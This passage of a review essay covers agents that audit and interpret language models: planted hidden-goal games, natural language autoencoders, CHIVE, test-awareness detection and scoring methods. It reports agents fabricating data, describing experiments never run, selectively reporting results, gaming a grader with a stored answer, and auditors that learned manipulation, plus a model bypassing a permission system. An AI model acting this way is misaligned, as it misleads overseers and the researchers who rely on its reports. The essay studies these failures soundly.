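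Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger agent might avoid many of these mistakes. Their results are therefore better evidence about how a small model uses interpretability tools than about what the tools can reveal. But they do show that tool developers can't assume an agent will reach the right answer just because a tool's output is informative.

### Natural language autoencoders

A tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences might help agents that struggle to interpret lists of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two language models. The verbaliser (AV) receives an activation vector h and writes a short text about it, and the reconstructor (AR) predicts h from that text alone. Training minimises the average of ‖h − AR(AV(h))‖². The activation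 is compressed into a readable paragraph, rather than the list of feature strengths that a sparse autoencoder produces.

Both models start as copies of the target and are first trained on summaries written by Claude. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for texts from which the activations can be reconstructed well. The finished systems recover 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

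Nothing in this process directly rewards a true description, and the texts contain many false details. For example, one attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a prompt that didn't contain it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims about the input against the input and found that broad themes were more reliable than specifics, and that claims recurring at several tokens were more likely to be true. Nobody can check claims about the model's thinking in this way.

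Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also tested its tool with an agent in the hidden-goal game. The researchers ran the agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 because that model had no knowledge of the published game. In a typical win, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe and ran the tool on the answer, and the tool's output described the behaviour as an example of known reward-model biases. Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12–15% of the time with the tool and under 3% without it, even when it had other interpretability tools.

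That is an improvement on the earlier agents, which relied on training data more than their access to internals suggests. They succeeded when their sparse autoencoder had been trained on the target's own data and failed when its training data left out the planted documents, so the autoencoder may have worked partly as another way to search those documents. By contrast, the researchers trained the natural language autoencoder only on generic text. It started as a copy of the target, so it already had some knowledge of the documents, but an auditor of a real model could make the same copy.

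Two choices make the result look better than it would in a first audit of an unknown model. The researchers trained the tool on a layer where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias. When they used a later layer, the descriptions mentioned some of the target's habits but not reward models. An auditor who didn't know the answer would have to try several layers, which would take considerable resources. The researchers also changed the grading rules to credit evidence from the model's internals, because they thought such evidence got too little weight under the old rules. The change is reasonable, but it favours a tool that produces this kind of evidence. They checked the new rules against 22 reports they had graded by hand.

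The tool didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the agent found, and its effect on the success rate depended on which data the agent could search. When the agent could search only the pretraining data, which contained the planted documents, it often found them almost immediately by searching for "reward model", and the tool gave no benefit. When it could also search the data from later training, it mostly searched that instead, and the tool raised its success rate.

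### Checking findings when nobody knows the answer

Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders in pre-release safety audits of its own models. These audits had no known correct answers to check against, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for independent evidence for what the tool suggested.

The most convincing case began when early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in Russian or other languages. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had identified the user as really being a Russian speaker well before it began to answer. One prompt mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, then searched for such examples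 and found them. The search supports their explanation because it could easily have found nothing, though retraining the model without those examples would be a stronger test of the cause.

In another case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a problem whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The interpretability tool's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that. The researchers then used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output. In the graph, both numbers contributed to the model's answer, but the one it had computed itself contributed more.

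The researchers could also test a description by editing it. The tool's description at the end of the first line of a couplet suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. The poem then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This supports the claim that the model plans its rhyme, but other parts of the model may also be involved, since the steering failed about half the time.

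The hardest claim to check is that a model suspects it is being tested and doesn't say so, because nobody can observe the suspicion directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied conditions that should make a model more or less suspicious. The tool reported suspicion more often on test transcripts than on real use, and less often when they made the tests more realistic. It also reported suspicion more often when they steered the model towards suspicion and less often when they steered it away. In ten of 16 evaluations, it flagged more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion. It also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. The researchers conclude that the measure can be used to compare tests, but not to estimate the probability that a model is suspicious.

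### CHIVE and behaviours that nobody planted

Three of the researchers who worked on natural language autoencoders then helped to test them on behaviours that nobody had planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built CHIVE, a system that searches a model's responses to real users for unexpected behaviour. An agent then edits the prompt in different ways to find out what causes it.

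In one example, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). Given 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but in 26 of 30 responses Gemma treated "max" as the upper limit and misstated the range. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", only one response in 30 repeated the mistake, which showed that the misleading names had caused it.

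CHIVE's agent also writes an explanation of each behaviour, but Karvonen and colleagues don't treat these as correct, since many are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Their answer key contains only the measured effects of the edits. A claim that an edit matters counts as true if the edit made the behaviour at least 50 percentage points more or less common, and false if it changed the behaviour's frequency by 15 points or less. They discarded the cases in between.

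To test interpretability tools, the researchers gave a second agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents were also allowed up to five calls to a tool that reads the target's activations. The scores below are for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the chance that the agent gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen true claim than to a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

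| Predicting agent | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the three agents, and two of the tools made Gemini clearly worse. Karvonen and colleagues also saw no improvement when they tried a second target model or allowed more tool calls. They had Claude Fable 5 spend a night looking for better prompts and settings for each tool. It's unlikely that they missed an easy way to make the tools work on this task.

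The tools did influence the agents' predictions. With the natural language autoencoder, Opus 4.8 predicted more often that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect and fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had one, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

In one case, plausible descriptions from the autoencoder misled the agent. A user asked Gemma about the goals that streamers set on Twitch, a video platform, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the agent wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the autoencoder, the agent had noticed that the name appeared nowhere else in the prompt and had answered correctly.

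The descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt the edit would change, but rarely connected them. Among 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the agent saw an explicit statement of the cause for only three. For the rest, it had to guess from hints that mostly repeated what was already in the conversation.

### Why the two tests disagree

The same kind of tool helped in the hidden-goal game and failed in CHIVE. The best-supported explanation is that planted behaviours leave unusual traces. A model with a secret goal may represent reward-model bias while writing an omelette recipe, which has nothing to do with that concept. In another experiment that Karvonen and colleagues describe, a model had to keep a word secret, and looking for active concepts that were absent from the prompt was a good way to find it. Gemma's mistake about randomNum leaves no such clue.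 The word "max" is already in the prompt, and the agent needs to find out whether it caused the error.

AuditBench's results fit this explanation fairly well. Examining the target model's internals helped when the model had been trained on documents about its own behaviour, which probably leave the most recognisable traces, but not when it had been trained differently.

The agents also had different tasks. In the hidden-goal game, an agent could follow up a vague hint by questioning the target, so a tool that was usually wrong could still be worth using. CHIVE's agents had to judge a claim without running any experiment on the target. Karvonen and colleagues had to impose this rule because an agent that could edit the prompt could measure the answer directly. They excluded steering and activation patching for a similar reason, so their result doesn't apply to agents that rely on patching,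 such as those of Haklay and colleagues.

How much an agent can learn without the tools also matters. The target in the game had learned to hide its goal, and agents with neither the new tool nor the training data almost never won. In CHIVE, reading the conversation alone was enough for a score of about 0.81. That left room to improve, but perhaps less than it seems, because nobody knows how many of the effects an agent could predict without running the edit.

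Poor tools are a less likely explanation. Karvonen and colleagues used Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' released autoencoder for Gemma, and it made reconstructions about as accurately as the systems in the earlier research did.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues might reply that their tool is meant to suggest hypotheses, which people then test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues examined this too, by describing four behaviours from the earlier research, including the sudden switch to Russian, to two older Claude models and asking them to guess the causes without access to internals. For every behaviour and model, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. This weakens the case for the tool as a source of ideas, but Karvonen and colleagues knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. The original investigators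 also had a reason to look for mistranslated training data in particular, while someone with three guesses would have to investigate each one.

The disagreement has practical consequences because Anthropic uses these tools in its published safety assessments. In one assessment, it stated that a model viewed its bypass of a permission system as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have bypassed the system without that view, which is a claim about cause. They recommend treating such claims as suggestive until someone tests them by changing the prompt or the activations. They also suggest reporting what a reader could have learned from the transcript alone, to show what the tool added.

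### What planted behaviours cannot show

A planted behaviour may be easier to find than a natural one. Further training on a narrow topic changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours which emerge gradually from ordinary training could be more spread out. The 2025 game was also easier because a small set of documents explained everything, and Anthropic doesn't expect real models to come with such a set. For another game, Anthropic trained three overt saboteurs, but their more serious behaviour was still planted, so the same problem remains.

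Some of the scores may also be too high because researchers developed their agents on the tests they reported. Anthropic used the hidden-goal game both to improve its investigator and to measure it. It took precautions against overfitting but acknowledged that the results may not be representative. Sheshadri and colleagues reduced the problem by developing their tools on only 12 of the 56 models. However, those 12 included the model that opposed AI regulation, which was their main example of sparse autoencoders helping.

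The games also provide little evidence about false alarms. AuditBench's agent knows that every target has a planted behaviour, and nine wrong guesses don't count against it if the tenth is right. In a real audit, the model may have no hidden behaviour, and somebody has to follow up every guess.

The success rates also don't show how much an audit misses. The red-teaming agent found seven of ten planted behaviours, but those ten weren't a random sample of all possible behaviours, because researchers can plant only behaviours they have already thought of. Even with a random sample, finding seven of ten would be compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

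An audit that finds nothing is limited evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden behaviour, and an audit finds it 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance of a hidden behaviour falls from 10% to 0.042 / (0.042 + 0.9), or about 4.5%. With the 22% success rate that AuditBench's agents averaged on the hardest targets, it falls only to 8%. For a behaviour that nobody planted, the detection rate is unknown, so an auditor can't do this calculation.

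## How the agents reach wrong conclusions

An agent may misread real results, describe weak results too favourably, report experiments it never ran, or produce whatever its grader rewards. The best safeguard depends on how the error arose. Researchers can tell that a report is wrong when they have planted the behaviour in a model themselves, but in ordinary research a wrong report looks much like a right one.

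Researchers have documented all of these failures in interpretability or auditing, but most of the statistics come from agents working in other sciences. Those agents run on the same kinds of language model and write similar reports, so interpretability agents probably fail in similar ways, though perhaps at different rates.

### Honest mistakes

Anthropic's investigator agent had trouble keeping track of where it was in a long investigation, which *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* lists among the problems a human auditor wouldn't have. The agent also often fixated on an early hypothesis. This is harmful because the hypothesis determines which experiments come next. If an agent decides that a feature responds to medical text and then tries only medical prompts, every result will seem to support the hypothesis. Agents can also abandon a good approach too soon, as Sheshadri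 and colleagues found with their auditor's tools.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that identified what was lowering its score but still worked on something else. The agent had to recover the physical parameters behind six sets of data, and was scored on its average across them. After four attempts it beat the reference result on four of the six (its own log says five), but a score of −12.1 on one problem lowered the average to −2.03. The agent's log correctly named this as the dominant problem. After one failed attempt to fix it, the agent spent its remaining budget on a problem where it already beat the reference. This raised the average by 0.07, whereas halving the −12.1 would have raised it by about 1.

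Agents also misjudge whether an experiment worked. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) scored the logs of agents trying to train a small language model faster or improve a hardware design. Only 16% of the results that agents judged to be improvements on the first task, and 29% on the second, beat the best result so far. On the hardware task, 20% of the results they judged not to be improvements actually were, so their judgments carried little information. Agents still based later experiments on 91% of the supposed improvements in the first task and 52% in the second.

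A correct result can come with a wrong explanation, which is especially serious in interpretability, where the explanation is usually the finding. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), agents looked for a way to tell particles apart by the timing of detector hits. The researchers gave one agent a false belief about electrons, which it rejected after examining the evidence. The agent then chose a different measure and defended it with three claims that its own tables contradicted. Four of the 15 agents outside the control condition defended a measure with physics that didn't fit their data.

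Interpretability methods can also find structure where there is none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it pictures of people, and found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. Similarly, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can give plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. An agent could therefore use a standard tool correctly, interpret the output sensibly, and still report a mechanism that doesn't exist. Repeating the analysis on an untrained copy of the target is an obvious control, but an agent may not think to run it.

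### Biased reporting

Goodfire found that its own research agents were "biased toward optimism" and describes three forms of this bias. In the first, an agent that can't finish an experiment makes up the data. A typical justification was that the agent couldn't download the dataset, so it would plot "the final log-linear trend that we'd expect to see".

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gave seven models tasks that no one could complete honestly. One task supplied a file of sensor readings that had column headings but no data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported loading 2,400 rows, gave figures for vibration and temperature, and wrote a maintenance schedule for machines that weren't in the file. All seven models generated synthetic data when the real data were missing, though some disclosed it. When Yang and colleagues removed the pressure to finish from the prompt, the models invented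 data just as often, but undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% to 3.2%, which gives a reviewer a better chance of noticing it.

The second form is positive spin. Goodfire's agents described an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal" and built a write-up around the one input in 100 that worked. Bai and colleagues found a more extreme case in an agent's study of the Mary-and-John task. A good circuit, run on its own, should retain most of the model's preference for the right name. The agent's circuit retained −4.2%, meaning it leaned slightly towards the wrong name, yet the agent concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" its hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published result, a risk that Haklay and colleagues also found. In another case from Bai and colleagues, an agent claimed to have found an important circuit, although removing it had only 0.73 times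 the effect of removing random components. Memory can't explain that claim, because the agent was studying an open question with no published answer.

In the third form, an agent mistakes a result caused by a bug for a breakthrough. Goodfire's example is an agent that makes a coding error, gets 100% accuracy and accepts the result. This can bias a whole project even if bugs are equally likely to help or hurt the results. An agent usually looks for a bug when a result is disappointing, so the bugs left in the code will mostly be ones that make the results look better.

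*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) followed two research projects, and the researchers read the agents' raw output and all the code they committed. They were surprised to find that the agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. Two projects are too few to show that the bias towards optimistic claims has gone, but they show that it isn't inevitable.

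### The arithmetic of selective reporting

Reporting only the best result can create a false finding even when every number in the report is correct. Suppose an agent tests 100 features for a link to some behaviour, no link exists, and the agent counts any result with p below 0.05 as a finding. Each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, so the agent will get 100 × 0.05 = 5 false findings on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. With only 14 tests, the chance is already above 50%. If the agent then reports only its best feature, readers can't tell that it tested 99 others.

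The standard remedy is a stricter threshold. Dividing 5% by the number of tests gives 0.05% here, which brings the chance of any false finding back below 5%. But this works only if someone knows how many tests the agent ran. That number is often large, because an agent can quickly write and run hundreds of analyses where a person who has to code each one may give up after a handful, and a sparse autoencoder has more than enough features to test.

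*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) measured how often agents reported significant results in simulated data that contained no real effects. The agents were asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". An analysis chosen in advance would give a significant result about 5% of the time, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported one 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88%. An agent would reach those rates by always reporting the most significant of about 15 and 41 independent tests, respectively. The prompt encourages agents to search for a result, so a more neutral one might give lower rates.

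The agents sometimes corrected for multiple tests, but this didn't solve the problem because they had looked at the data before deciding which analyses to count. In a study of immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, yet it chose the same analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. The behaviour varies between models. On data from a well-known economics paper, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept to one analysis throughout.

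Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that would be impossible with a human researcher. They reset the agent, run it again on many random subsamples of the data, and record how often it picks the same analysis. From this they estimate

λ = Pr(agent picks the analysis | result looks at least as favourable as the original) / Pr(agent picks the analysis).

If the choice doesn't depend on the result, λ is 1. If it does, Bayes' rule gives a corrected p-value of λ × p, so a reported p of 0.03 becomes 0.06 when λ is 2. In simulations, this correction brought the rate of false findings close to 5%. The method requires many extra agent runs, and it works only for claims with a valid p-value. Many interpretability claims, such as a description of what an attention head does, don't have one.

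Agents also select favorable results when no p-values are involved. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani et al., 2026) describes a case study in which agents ran many near-identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that they knew what they were doing. Most of the claimed improvement disappeared once the investigators removed the selection that the task didn't allow.

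### Experiments that aren't in the code

Some agents report experiments they never ran. Tan has seen interpretability agents claim to have run ablation studies (removing a component and measuring the effect) when their code contained none. Other agents claimed "causal validation" but used checks that weren't causal.

Agents often seem to misreport their own work. Fei and colleagues examined 800 runs by eight agents on 100 tasks taken from published science. In 72.1% of the runs, the report described a method that the code didn't implement, and in 60.5% it made a claim that no experiment in the run supported. A judge agent with access to the code and logs identified these failures. In a comparison on 50 runs, human experts disagreed with about 15% of the failures the judge flagged, so the rates are approximate, but the problem would still be widespread even after a sizeable correction.

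Fei and colleagues think that agents write up the work they planned to do. That makes sense, because an agent typically begins with a detailed plan that reads like a paper's methods section. If the agent simplifies the experiment halfway through and doesn't update the plan, the final report will describe the original version.

Some of these discrepancies look more like carelessness than spin. Bai and colleagues found an agent that used only the first 20 examples to measure a correlation and didn't say so. The agent reported 0.66, but the full dataset gave 0.72, so the shortcut had made its result look worse. Human researchers leave gaps too. One human-written project lacked the code for two experiments reported in its paper, though the researchers may well have run them.

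Numbers that seem invented are often real results that the agent has mislabelled. *Into the Unknown* (2026) had nine agents write 135 papers on open scientific problems, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work that was never done or gave numbers that contradicted the record. Alfaqeeh and colleagues then labelled 256 numbers from 18 of these papers by hand. Roughly four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. Bai and colleagues describe the same error in interpretability research. An agent reported a neuron's average support value over the full set as +0.13, but that figure came from a single translation task.

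These errors are easy to miss, because a reviewer who searches the files for the number will probably find it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues automated this search, and it accepted 87–95% of the misattributed numbers. In one paper, the value 0.1000 appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the closest match was a configuration setting. To catch these errors, a reviewer has to find out which run produced the number.

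### Gaming the grader

An agent can also learn, or work out, what its grader rewards and deliver that instead of good research. Fei and colleagues found an example in quantum error correction, where an agent had to search for the best way to modify an error-correcting code. The agent wrote a real search program but put the search behind a setting that was off by default, so when the grader ran the submission, it returned a stored answer. The agent had described this in the program's documentation, where anyone who read it would have found out, but the score didn't show it.

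Training can make this kind of behaviour a habit. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, October 2026) describes auditing agents trained by rewarding successful audits. The agents questioned their targets over several turns of conversation and didn't examine the targets' internals.

The first reward was a score for how concerning an ordinary production model's behaviour appeared. The second was a pass or fail on targets with a behaviour planted in their system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. Under both rewards, the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions they hadn't established. Those trained on the first reward often pressured the target into confessing, while those trained on the second became aggressive and manipulative.

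The first reward failed because an auditor that provokes a harmless model into saying something disturbing scores higher than one that correctly finds nothing wrong. The pass-or-fail reward did have a correct answer, but a judge that sees only whether the auditor reached that answer may not detect that the auditor guessed.

Rosu and Wang made two changes. First, they had a judge model compare two investigations of the same target in the same scenario and reward the better one. Both auditors then have the same evidence available, so the judge can see when one claims more than the evidence supports. Second, they made half of the training targets harmless. If every target had a hidden problem, an auditor could always raise an alarm and never be wrong. With the harmless targets included, that strategy fails half the time, and they found that they needed these targets to keep false positives low.

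They applied this training to Claude Haiku 4.5 and compared it with the much larger Claude Opus 4.6.

| Measure | Trained Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Audit quality | 72.7 | 68.0 |
| False-positive calibration (higher is better) | 99.6 | Not given |
| Realism of the investigation | 14.0 | 13.1 |

Without a false-positive figure for Opus, the comparison doesn't show which model raises fewer false alarms. After training, the auditor mostly ran controlled experiments, varying the scenario and comparing the target's responses, and stopped pushing it to confess. The training also helped with the AuditBench models, whose behaviours are harder to find because they come from training rather than a system prompt. But the reward still depends on a judge model's opinion, which a persuasive enough auditor might also learn to exploit.

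### Which failures better models may remove

Goodfire expects many of its agents' bad habits to "go away as base models become more capable". In the meantime, it uses critic agents to catch them.

The evidence on invented results supports Goodfire's view. Fei and colleagues found them in 3 of 100 runs each with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 36 of 100 with Qwen 3.7 Max. Honest mistakes should become rarer too, since they come from poor judgement or memory. Fei and colleagues doubt that anyone can correct fixation from outside the model, because an agent that never thinks of a second hypothesis leaves a checker nothing to compare. But pooling many runs did help Anthropic's investigator.

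Researchers disagree more about unsupported claims. Fei and colleagues found them at nearly the same rate in all eight agents and predict that stronger models won't eliminate them. They think agents can already check a report against its own files but aren't required to. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tabulate newer results from *Into the Unknown* that are more encouraging.

| Agent | Papers that passed the integrity check (of 15) | Average share of integrity criteria met |
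|---|---|---|
| Astra 6 | 11 | 97.8% |
| Sol 5.6 | 6 | 88.7% |
| Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% |
| Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 64.6% |
| Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0 | 54.4% |

The top three agents, which Fei and colleagues didn't study, lead by a wide margin. Progress hasn't been steady, since Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8, and Opus 5.5 then did better than both. The judge was GPT-6-Astra, which might have favoured OpenAI's agents. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, it ranked the groups of developers in the same order but passed twice as many papers, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the pass rates.

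An agent may also find a critical flaw while reviewing its own work and still report the same conclusion. This happened in 82.5% of Fei and colleagues' runs, though they consider this category harder to label reliably. They suggest that the software around the agent could refuse to accept a report until the agent has changed either the result or the claim.

Greater ability is least likely to prevent wrong conclusions when the incentive is wrong. In *Into the Unknown*, Opus 5.5 met 90% of the integrity criteria, yet when the prompt asked for something compelling, it produced a significant result from data with no effects more than half the time. A faster and more skilled agent may do this more often, because it can try more analyses before it reports one. Rosu and Wang got manipulative auditors from one reward and methodical ones from another, a difference that is hard to explain by ability.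 These failures can occur without any intent to deceive, and intentional deception needs different safeguards.

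## Scoring an agent's explanation

In an auditing game, the graders know which behaviour they trained into the target model. Nobody knows the correct explanation for most features and circuits in ordinary models, so researchers score an agent's explanations in other ways. Some researchers compare an explanation with one that human researchers have published. Others check whether it predicts which texts activate a feature, or run an experiment on the target model. These scores measure different things, and an explanation can do well on one of them and still be wrong.

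### Comparing the agent with published research

Haklay and colleagues tested their agent on six circuits that human researchers had already explained.

| Task | Target model | Components | Groups in the published analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete "John gave a drink to" with "Mary" | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| The same task | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Complete "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32 | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
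| Finish the acronym for "Chief Executive Officer" after "CE" | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Name the colour of an object mentioned earlier | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Name the object in a given box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

Each published analysis sorts the circuit's components into groups and describes what each group does. A judge model, GPT-5, reads one of the agent's explanations and picks the human description that fits it best. Haklay and colleagues then calculate three measures.

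Component functionality accuracy is the share of components for which the judge picks the right group. Cluster functionality accuracy applies the same idea to the clusters that the agent's second stage produces. The judge matches each cluster's description to a human group, and the score is

(1/m) Σⱼ (1/|Kⱼ|) Σ_{c∈Kⱼ} 1[ŷ(c) = y(c)].

Here m is the number of clusters, Kⱼ is one cluster, ŷ(c) is the group the judge chose for component c, and y(c) is the component's group in the published analysis. The bracket equals 1 if the two groups match and 0 otherwise. For example, if the judge matches a cluster of ten heads to the name movers, and the published analysis lists seven of them as name movers, the cluster scores 0.7.

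Component assignment accuracy compares the agent's clusters with the human groups, without using the descriptions. The clusters are paired with the groups in whichever way gives the most overlap, and the score is the share of components that land in the matching group.

For comparison, Haklay and colleagues ran a one-shot system with the same language model. It worked from a fixed set of results, which came from running every tool on ten prompts, with ten randomly chosen prompts for the patching experiments. Both systems came fairly close to the human analyses but didn't consistently match them, and the agent did no better overall than the one-shot system. Either the agent's own experiments added little, or these measures can't detect what they added.

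The measures are coarse. The judge answers a multiple-choice question, and for the task about years it has only two options, a group containing only MLPs and a group containing only attention heads. An agent that separated the heads from the MLPs and learned nothing else would get a perfect assignment score.

### When the published answer is doubtful

Some of the agent's apparent mistakes may be errors in the published research. One paper describes head 2.6 in Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", which attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then tested the head on 150 ordinary texts, and the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. That is probably far more often than chance, so the label has some basis, but it doesn't fit most cases.

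The box task has a similar problem on a larger scale. The published analysis labels 40 heads "value fetchers", meaning that they find the object in the right box and copy it. Haklay and colleagues checked all 40 on 500 examples. The share of examples in which a head attended most to the correct object ranged from 2% to 90%, and it was below half for 28 of the 40. For one head, the logit lens ranked a wrong object first in 66% of cases. An agent that described this head accurately could score lower for disagreeing with the published analysis.

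### Memory and guesswork

The agent may also have memorized the published answer, as Claude Opus 4.1 had for the Mary-and-John circuit. When Haklay and colleagues asked about the circuit, Claude correctly named all three name movers and all four heads that steer them, without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit, but with more mistakes.

This was easy to miss because Claude never mentioned during its analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations didn't use the paper's terminology. Its scores were also imperfect, so an imperfect score is no evidence that an agent worked without help from memory.

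A model can also guess the explanation. Claude didn't recognise the box circuit, but from one example it proposed that the circuit links each object to its box, finds the box in question and copies the object. This is broadly what the human researchers had found. Only a few circuits are well studied, and most of them do simple things, so a sensible guess will often earn some credit.

Haklay and colleagues tested how much the agent relied on memory by corrupting its experimental results. They shuffled each result and mixed the shuffled version with the real one:

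(1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result.

At α = 0 the agent sees the true results, and at α = 1 it sees only noise. If it were reciting the paper from memory, noise should have little effect on its accuracy. On the Mary-and-John task, accuracy changed little at lower noise levels but fell substantially once α passed 0.7, for both the agent and the one-shot system, so memory alone can't explain the scores.

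The flat part of the curve could reflect Claude's memory, but it could also mean that the real pattern survives a lot of noise. Suppose a head puts 0.87 of its attention on the right name. At α = 0.7, about 0.26 stays there and about 0.61 moves to a random token, which is different in every prompt. The right name keeps its share each time, so anyone comparing ten prompts could still find it. The fall at high noise shows that bad results can override what Claude remembers, but memory may still help when the results agree with it.

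A cleaner solution is to use circuits that nobody has written about. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) does this with 84 small transformers containing 163 components. Each transformer starts as a short program, such as one that tracks what fraction of the tokens so far are "x", and this program serves as the answer key. Software compiles the program into a transformer, and further training makes the weights look more natural while keeping each step of the program in its own component.

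Khan and colleagues ran their agent, HyVE, with four language models. The agent had to put each component into one of five categories, describe what the component does, and work out what task the whole circuit performs. Two judge models scored the written answers, and the lower score counted.

| Model behind HyVE | Correct category | Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | Correct task |
|---|---|---|---|
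| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Qwen 3 Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% |

The category scores look better than they are, because always guessing the most common category would be right 44% of the time. The descriptions are a harder test, and even the best models got little more than half the available points. The judges agreed well with human raters on a sample of ten circuits, so judging errors probably weren't the main reason for the low scores.

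### Predicting where a feature responds

Because a feature usually has no published explanation to compare with, researchers check whether a label predicts the feature's activity. EleutherAI treats a label as a classifier, which should pick out most of the texts that activate the feature (recall) and few of the texts that don't (precision). For example, if a feature responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the label "the word 'stop'" has good recall but poor precision, because it also matches "bus stop". The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is precise but misses "won't stop".

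Detection and fuzzing, which InterpAgent also uses, apply this idea with a judge model. Detection tests whether the label picks out the right passages, and fuzzing tests whether it fits the tokens marked within them. Their scores can differ. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a label that scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The label described the right kind of token but was too vague about the surrounding text.

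Parkhamchuk and Payne used both tests in their study of 50 Gemma-2 features, in which they judged 38% of the automatic labels to be failures. They built an agent to fix those failures and gave it tools for writing test sentences, sampling weaker activations and steering. They also asked human interpretability experts to explain the features using prompt tests and steering. They scored the automatic labels, the agent's explanations and the experts' explanations on 27 of the features.

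| Method | Detection | Fuzzing | Text similarity | Average | Features on which it scored best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's one-shot tool | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The agent only matched the tool it was meant to improve on, and the experts did much worse than both. Parkhamchuk and Payne offer this as weak evidence that scores have a ceiling. Many features respond to a messy mixture of things, so perhaps no short label can score well on them.

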